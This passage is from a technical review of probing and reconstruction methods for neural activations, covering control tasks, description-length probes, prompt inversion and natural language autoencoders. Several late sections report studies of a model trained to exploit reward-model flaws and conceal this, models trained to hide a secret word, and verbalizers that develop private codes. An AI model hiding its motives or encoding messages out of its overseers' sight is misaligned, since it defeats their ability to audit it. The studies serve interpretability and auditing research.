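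Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite position. They treated probing as estimating the mutual information between a label and the activations, using the same lower bound as for pictures, so the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated. They also objected that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, and asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising when memorising words is part of knowing a language.

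Their argument ultimately makes probing rather pointless. If every sentence has its own activations, a perfect probe can recover the sentence, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. (Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar assumption for many language models.) A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language, and every layer would get the same score.

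Real probes don't reach that point. Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they identify the word. But in Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty when reading BERT and 0.23 bits when reading fastText. They had trained 50 probes for each estimate and chosen the best on validation data. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the probes' errors, which, by the difference identity, must have been larger for BERT.

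They argue for using the strongest probe, but conclude that future work should define how easy information is to extract, and mention the paper by Xu and colleagues as a possible starting point. Such a definition would be very close to V-information.

Control tasks have a weakness too, because a high score can come partly from the activations and not from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other evidence there suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, since the labels depend on the word and the activations may well identify the word.

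The choice between the two kinds of control may matter less in practice. In tests on part-of-speech labels in English, French and Spanish, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity largely agrees with the kind of baseline that Pimentel and colleagues used.

For a picture decoder, "learning the task" means learning what photographs look like, and the unconditional decoder measures how well that knowledge predicts the picture without h. Subtracting its score removes the contribution of that knowledge but not that of the decoder's skill at deciphering h, which is what the two sides disagree about.

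### Counting the effort of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes the effort of learning in the measurement. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count.

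One way to do this is the online code. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they retrain after every block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

If the activations represent the labels in a simple way, the probe becomes good after a few examples and the total stays short. Voita and Titov used ELMo and the same kind of control task, with these results:

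| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels (kilobits) | Code length, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the code for the random labels is nearly twice as long. For real labels, layer 1 has a clearly shorter code than layer 2, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher for layer 2. The two layers' accuracies are so close that changing the random seed can reverse their order, but their order by code length stayed the same.

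This measure would suit picture decoders. If training never repeats a picture, the decoder's losses on each new batch, taken before it learns from that batch, add up to the length of an online code. Finzi and colleagues use a similar quantity, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as a rough estimate of "epiplexity", the structure that a model has learned from its data, as distinct from content it can't predict at all. For Darlow and Storkey's ResNet, such a curve would be another way to check whether PixelCNN++ merely learns to decode the late representation more slowly than the early one.

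### Recent additions

A probe score also needs reference points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares it with a floor, which is how well some simple inputs already predict the target, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. The normalised score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the test data changed, the representation stayed about as good, but the data became less informative. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 percent of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 percent after it.

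The paper, a preprint by an independent researcher, also re-examines four well-known claims about what language models represent. Some hold up against a floor computed from the input text alone, while the text largely explains others. A picture decoder could have a similar floor, such as the score of a decoder that sees only the class label and the average colour. This floor is harder to beat than the score of an unconditional decoder, which a layer can beat easily if it has kept the average colour.

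*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tries to predict from a model's activations which of five ingredients the model will avoid in a dish. Always guessing the more common answer for each ingredient is right 77.4 percent of the time, and the probes do only modestly better. The paper compares a linear probe with a nonlinear one to distinguish information that is absent from information that is present in a nonlinear form. This works if the nonlinear probe succeeds, but if both fail, the information may be absent or may need a better probe.

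*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) makes a different argument, based on the size of the probe. A probe whose parameters can store only P bits can't memorise many more than P random yes-or-no labels, so high accuracy on a large training set must draw on knowledge already in the model. This holds for labels that are unpredictable without the model, but many labels follow a short rule, such as whether a sentence ends in a question mark, and a small probe can learn such a rule without memorising the labels.

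### A set of controls

Researchers should repeat at least some runs of a picture decoder to measure how much scores vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues note that estimates of V-information can fall slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero, and they allow a tolerance of 0.01 bits for text tasks. A picture has thousands of colour values, so a sensible tolerance for pictures would probably be several nats or more.

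One check is to train at least three sizes of decoder for each layer, along with an unconditional decoder of each size. As the decoders get larger, the losses should fall and then level off, and the difference between layers should settle. If that difference is still changing at the largest size, the ranking of the layers may change with a larger decoder.

The shuffled-h control gives each picture the representation of another picture and trains a decoder on these false pairs. This decoder should score the same as the unconditional one. A worse score means that the extra input causes overfitting, as class labels did for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. A better score means that the unconditional decoder needs more training or that information is leaking in some other way. Another useful control trains the decoder on true pairs and shuffles h only at test time. The score should then become much worse,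 because h now belongs to the wrong picture. If it hardly changes, the decoder wasn't using h.

**An untrained network** with the same layers but random weights gives a baseline. This baseline should be well above zero, since even random layers keep a lot of their input. In the study by Darlow and Storkey, one layer had a higher bound before training than after it. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can be due to training, and a code-length measure may show this difference more clearly than the final score. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, the first layer of trained ELMo reached 97.8 percent accuracy with a code length of 192 kilobits, while the first layer of a version with random weights above the word vectors reached 95.7 percent with 294 kilobits.

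One test is to scramble h by applying a fixed, reversible transformation to the activations before passing them to the decoder. The true information stays the same, so any change in the score is a change in the gap between the score and the true information.

A rotation R of a list of activations is too easy. The decoder multiplies h by a learned matrix M, and it can undo the rotation by learning MR⁻¹ instead, since

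(MR⁻¹)(Rh) = Mh

The V-information is therefore unchanged, and a lower score would point to a problem with training. For a harder test, split h into halves a and b and replace b with b + g(a), where g is a fixed random network. Subtracting g(a) restores h, but the decoder has to learn g before it can read b properly. Its score will probably fall, and the size of the fall shows how far a mere change of code can move the measurement. (Rounding can destroy the last digits, so researchers should check that they can recover h.)

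**Known information.** To test the method, a coin flip makes each of the same 100 pixels black or white in every picture, and the decoder receives the 100 flips, arranged as a map, in place of h. The mutual information is exactly 100 bits, or 69 nats, so the decoder should score 69 nats better than an unconditional decoder trained on the same altered pictures. If it doesn't, the method can't be trusted to detect the smallest fall that Darlow and Storkey measured in a ResNet, which was 67 nats. An i-RevNet would test the other extreme, because its layers keep the whole input.

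In a variant of this test, each flip determines whether one colour value is odd or even. The mutual information is again 100 bits, but PixelCNN++ would probably recover only part of it, because it builds its predictions from smooth curves, which are poorly suited to giving every second value a higher probability. The version with a separate probability for each of the 256 values could do much better.

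### Two layers that change places

The following invented results are average losses, in nats per picture, for decoders of three sizes. In this example, repeated runs differ by about 10 nats.

| Decoder | Loss without h | Loss with layer A | Loss with layer B | V-information, A | V-information, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7,900 | 7,600 | 7,450 | 300 | 450 |
| Medium | 7,700 | 7,250 | 7,200 | 450 | 500 |
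| Large | 7,560 | 6,950 | 7,080 | 610 | 480 |

Layer B has more usable information than layer A for the small and medium decoders, but less for the large one. Both results can hold because usable information depends on the decoder family. A researcher who trained only the small decoder could correctly report that B is easier for it to read, but would be wrong to conclude that A has lost more of the picture.

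In the table, going from the small to the large decoder raises the lower bound by 650 nats for layer A and by 370 for layer B. Since the large decoder's bound can't exceed the true mutual information, the small decoder's bound must be below it by at least those amounts. This conclusion depends only on the averages being accurate, not on knowing H(x).

Between the medium and large decoders, the V-information of layer B falls from 500 to 480 nats because the unconditional decoder's loss improves by 140 nats, while the loss with B improves by only 120. Enlarging the decoder family can never raise the minimum loss, with or without h, but it can raise or lower the difference between the two losses.

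This table alone doesn't show which layer holds more mutual information with the input. If A feeds into B and no connection skips A, the data processing inequality implies that A holds at least as much as B, even though the small decoder gave the opposite ranking.

Suppose that scrambling layer A raises the large decoder's loss from 6,950 to 7,300 nats. The V-information drops by 350 nats, even though the scrambled layer holds just as much information. The large decoder's 130-nat difference between A and B is much smaller, so a difference in how the two layers encode the input could easily explain it on its own.

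### Present, accessible and used

Claims about what a layer keeps of a detail in the picture, such as the trees behind a truck, come in three strengths. The information may be present, meaning that h and the trees are statistically dependent. It may be accessible to a given family of models, meaning that a model from that family can predict the trees better with h than without it. Or the network may use it, meaning that the part of h that carries information about the trees affects what the network does next.

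If any one decoder does better on new pictures with h than it could have without it, h contains information about them. A decoder's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Whether the information is accessible can be shown or refuted for one family of decoders at a time, subject to the usual doubts about training. PixelCNN++ is a strange choice for testing what the classifier itself could read. The step after layer 3 in the Nash classifier is a single linear layer, so a family of linear models would be much closer.

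A decoder's score cannot show that a network uses the information in a layer, because the score depends only on the input x and the layer's activations h, and use depends on what comes after h. Suppose two networks are identical up to and including layer 3, where some units carry information about the trees in a picture. The weights leading out of these units are zero in the first network and large in the second. Every picture produces the same h in both networks, so every decoder gets the same score on both, but only the second network can use the information about the trees.

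To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the input the same, and see whether the output changes. They can remove part of h (ablation) or replace it with the corresponding part from another input (patching). In language models, they can also edit a written explanation of an activation and feed the result back into the model.

Such experiments have found information that is easy to read but has no effect on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image transformers trained to count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching these activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count. So a low decoder score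 doesn't show that a layer is unimportant either.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in models that match opening and closing brackets. A probe's predictions of how deeply the brackets were nested correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on the harder tests, but cutting attention to the bracket that needed closing made accuracy collapse.

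Interventions also need controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into features and compares those that matter to both the probe and the model with those that matter only to the probe. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. The output stayed coherent throughout, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply broken the model.

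To test whether the classifier uses the trees behind the truck, one could take the average difference in h between truck pictures with and without trees, and subtract it from the activations of a picture with trees. If the subtraction worked, samples from the decoder should show trucks without trees. If the class scores then stay the same, the classifier probably doesn't need the trees to recognise the truck, although it might be using a second record of them in h that the decoder doesn't rely on. If the scores change, the trees may be the reason, provided that subtracting a random vector of the same length changes them much less.

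## Applying reconstruction to language-model activations

A language model gives an exact probability to every token of a text, given the tokens before it. If it also receives an activation h from another model, it is a decoder q(x|h), so text needs no special equivalent of PixelCNN++. Here x is the text up to some token, and h is usually one layer's activation at that token.

Researchers use reconstruction on language models in two directions. Some train a model to recover the text x from h. The average log-probability of the true text then gives the same bound on I(x;h) as for pictures, with the same difficulty over H(x). Others have one model describe h in words and another model rebuild h from the description alone. If z is the description and the rebuilding model supplies a distribution q(h|z), then

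I(h;z) ≥ H(h) + E[log q(h|z)]

This bounds how much information the description carries about the activation. The two quantities are connected. In a model without randomness, x determines h, and the describing model sees only h, so

I(h;z) = I(x;z) ≤ I(x;h)

For one fixed model, any information the description gives about the activation is therefore also information about the text. The description can still be useful, because computation can make information easier to use without adding any. But neither quantity can isolate what a model "thinks" beyond what it has read.

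### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts to a language model almost surely produce different last-token activations, so in exact arithmetic the true value of I(x;h) is H(x), the entropy of the prompt. Their recovery algorithm rebuilds the prompt from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed activation.

In the worst case, the algorithm has to try the whole vocabulary at every position, but in practice gradients guide it to the right token much sooner. On GPT-2, a 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when the algorithm tried candidates in random order. The method also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

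But it needs the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a long prompt efficiently from the last activation alone, although the theorem implies that this is possible in principle. With finite precision, however, an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than activations, so some prompts must share one. Most of those possible prompts are gibberish, so real documents may still all have distinct activations.

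*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because many of their components are many-to-one. A search over arbitrary inputs can find one that gives nearly the right output but looks nothing like the original. The paper therefore calls a model invertible if somebody can find an inverse in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. But we learn little about a model from the fact that its prompt can be recovered, because their theorem also covers random initial weights. An untrained model that can't complete a sentence preserves the prompt as perfectly as a trained one.

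If a language model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, any lossless encoding of the question identifies Texas to a reader who knows geography, whether or not the model has worked this out. Recovering the question from the model's activations therefore can't show whether the model has identified Texas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how other researchers tested this in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

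### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models. In an NLA, the code is English text.

The model under study, the target model, stays frozen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run a large amount of text through it, collect the activations of one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale each activation to length 1. Two modified copies of the target model then do the work:

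- The activation verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the activation takes the place of a word's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents the word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
- The activation reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original, AR(z).

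Both train to reduce the average squared error L = E‖h − AR(z)‖². The reported score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L/V

where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Training can't start from plain copies, because the verbalizer has never been given a deep layer's activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 writes the summaries from the text alone, so at this stage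 the verbalizer has learned to write what a good reader of the text would write.

The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions of an activation that lead to a reconstruction closer to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen GPUs.

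L doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE went up. To prevent this, training penalizes the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token predictions and those it made just after the warm start. The penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the summaries, but it doesn't measure whether the content is true.

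### From variance explained to nats

FVE looks like a measure of information, but converting it to nats takes two more ingredients. Squared error corresponds to a Gaussian forecast, as it did for pictures. Suppose that the forecast for h is centred on AR(z) and has the same variance σ² in each of the d dimensions. Then

E[log q(h|z)] = −(d/2) ln(2πσ²) − L/(2σ²)

The noise scale σ² has to be fitted, and the best value is L/d. This gives an average log-probability of −(d/2) ln(2πe L/d). The other ingredient is H(h). If the activations themselves were Gaussian, with their variance spread evenly over all dimensions, the bound would take a simple form:

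I(h;z) ≥ (d/2) ln(V/L) = −(d/2) ln(1 − FVE)

For d = 4,096 and an FVE of 0.72, this is about 2,600 nats.

If the variance is uneven, the same FVE can correspond to a very different amount of information. Suppose that ten directions hold 80 percent of the variance, and that the description removes 90 percent of the variance in those ten and none in the other 4,086. The FVE is again 0.72, but if everything is Gaussian, the description carries only 11.5 nats. The bound with a single noise scale would be about −650 nats, mainly because the variance of the remaining error in the ten main directions is over 100 times what that scale allows for. Using a separate noise scale for each direction would recover the 11.5 nats.

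H(h) is also hard to define. A finite set of prompts produces a finite set of activations, and a continuous model can assign arbitrarily high density to those points, as normalising flows can to whole-number colour values. As with continuous inputs, getting a finite value requires rounding the activations or adding noise.

A retrieval test can give a lower bound without an estimate of H(h). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites one by Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar system. In that test, descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. If the candidates were drawn at random, the descriptions carry at least 6.4 nats of information about the activation, out of the 6.9 that such a test can detect. Chalnev took the result mainly as a sign that the cycle of describing and rebuilding works, not that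 the descriptions are good. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### False details that fit the theme

To check the descriptions against the texts that had produced the activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract each checkable claim and judge whether the text supported it. Claims about the general theme were supported more often than specific ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention. Most false claims were similarly wrong in detail but related to the subject.

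The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that it reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

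In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims in the description. He took a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims tested. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that most of it comes from the general subject.

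Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose true content he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the reconstruction mostly stopped depending on these false statements but still depended on true ones.

A private code does not lower I(h;z). If the verbalizer always writes "mouse" for "rabbit", its description identifies the activation as well as a true one would, and a reconstructor trained alongside it learns the substitution. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether the description is correct.

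Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the descriptions into French. FVE fell only slightly, so any such codes don't depend on word order or exact phrasing. But a code that used "mouse" to mean "rabbit" would survive translation, with "souris" standing for "lapin". Detecting such a code requires a separately trained reconstructor, as in Dingeto's experiment, or a check of the descriptions' claims.

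### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to the target model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit.

They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference Δ between them gave a direction in which to push the original activation:

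h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At steering strengths α of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

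Another test makes it less likely that the rabbit result arose only because the push favours the words in the edited text. A prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered in the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, even though the edit didn't name any answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

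They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the edit acts like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the answer, but not that it contains a belief. A similar doubt applies to the rabbit, since pushing an activation towards "mouse" might work even if the activation had contained no plan for a rhyme. Making the same edit at a position where the description doesn't mention a rabbit would help distinguish the two cases.

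### The privileged-information test

A description of an activation can be true but contain only what a person could learn by reading the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be accessed from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two older verbalizers. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy of a language model that has had no further training, while LIT trains a language model to answer questions about the activations at all positions of a layer.

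The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and asked, for example, for the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues compared the verbalizers with an ordinary language model that saw only the text and the question. In another comparison, they trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and gave the ordinary model only that reconstruction. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

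| Question | LIT, reading activations | Reader with the original text | Reader with reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

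The reader with reconstructed text did at least as well as LIT on four of the six questions, and LIT was significantly better on the two about athletes. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, compared with 0.64 for both LIT and the reader with the original text. High accuracy on these questions may therefore show only that the target model's activations still encode the input.

To test for knowledge that only the target model has, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies. LIT got 72 percent of the home countries right when they fitted the people's names, but 3 percent when the attributes were shuffled so that the names gave no clue. When the attributes were made up, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

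The verbalizer may have scored zero because it failed to read the facts, or because the target had not retrieved them while processing that particular text. In a later, less ambiguous experiment, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so the target's activations could not contain them. LIT still gave the "right" answer between 12 and 45 percent of the time. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but only a verbalizer that had learned the made-up answers could guess them.

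### Replies from the builders of verbalizers

Li and colleagues tested question-answering verbalizers, not NLAs, on models of about 8 billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all of their own evaluations, and they write that they use the scores to compare NLAs with one another. They suggest that a verbalizer given a single activation has less opportunity to make new inferences than a model that rereads the whole text, but they admit that the verbalizer could still describe things the activation doesn't encode.

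Their best evidence of something beyond the input comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA, but without the training data, identified the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights also contained information about the supposed flaws, which is the overlap that Li and colleagues warn about. This may not matter to an auditor as long as the finding is true, but it weakens the evidence that the information was in the activation. One control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still reports the motive.

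*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to a direct reply. Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper. They had the open model Qwen3-8B infer the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer from either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

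By the data processing inequality, the descriptions can't contain more information about the writer than the text does. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate from the text alone. The gain is in information that Qwen3-8B can use, and it may come partly from what the verbalizer learned in training. Even so, the gain counters the objection that the descriptions just repeat the input without making it more useful.

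The result was less encouraging when Bazzani and Mossing asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The text alone isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, whatever changes they made to the method. On questions about a book's period, accuracy even declined with further training while the reconstruction kept getting better, so a description with a higher FVE is not always more useful.

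Information about the model itself becomes measurable when the model varies. If w stands for the weights, I(h;w|x) is the information that an activation h adds about them once the text x is known. It is zero for a single fixed model but can be positive across several. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word, which a reader with only the prompt would have had to guess.

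### Separating inversion from answering

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce invented content. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they injected into the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

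*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns the control used by Li and colleagues into a method. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing any question. A separate, frozen model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error was already in the reconstruction.

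The inverter first trains to maximise the log-probability of the original text, which is what the bound on I(x;h) requires. In the preference training that follows, it writes eight reconstructions of each text, and another model scores them by how well they support correct answers. A separate rule adds credit for correct names and numbers. Training then makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This probably loosens the bound, because the inverter is no longer trained to match the probabilities of the texts.

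It raised the combined score for answers to questions about gist and detail from 0.389 to 0.624 with a small inverter reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best of the verbalizers that answer questions directly scored 0.492. But it also made the reconstructions more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5 to 36.6 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a type of text outside the training data. Llama-3.1-8B served as its own inverter. They compared the method with three verbalizers that answer directly: UAV, Activation Oracle and LatentQA, which Li and colleagues tested under the name LIT.

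| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

Invented names were already rare before preference training, so the improvement comes from separating reconstruction from question answering. A verbalizer trained to answer every question will give a name even when it can't recover one from the activation, while a separate reader can leave the question unanswered if the reconstruction doesn't contain a name. The inverter still almost never recovers the right name, even though the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activation identifies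 it. After preference training, the method is no better at determining a patient's sex than a model that has seen no text.
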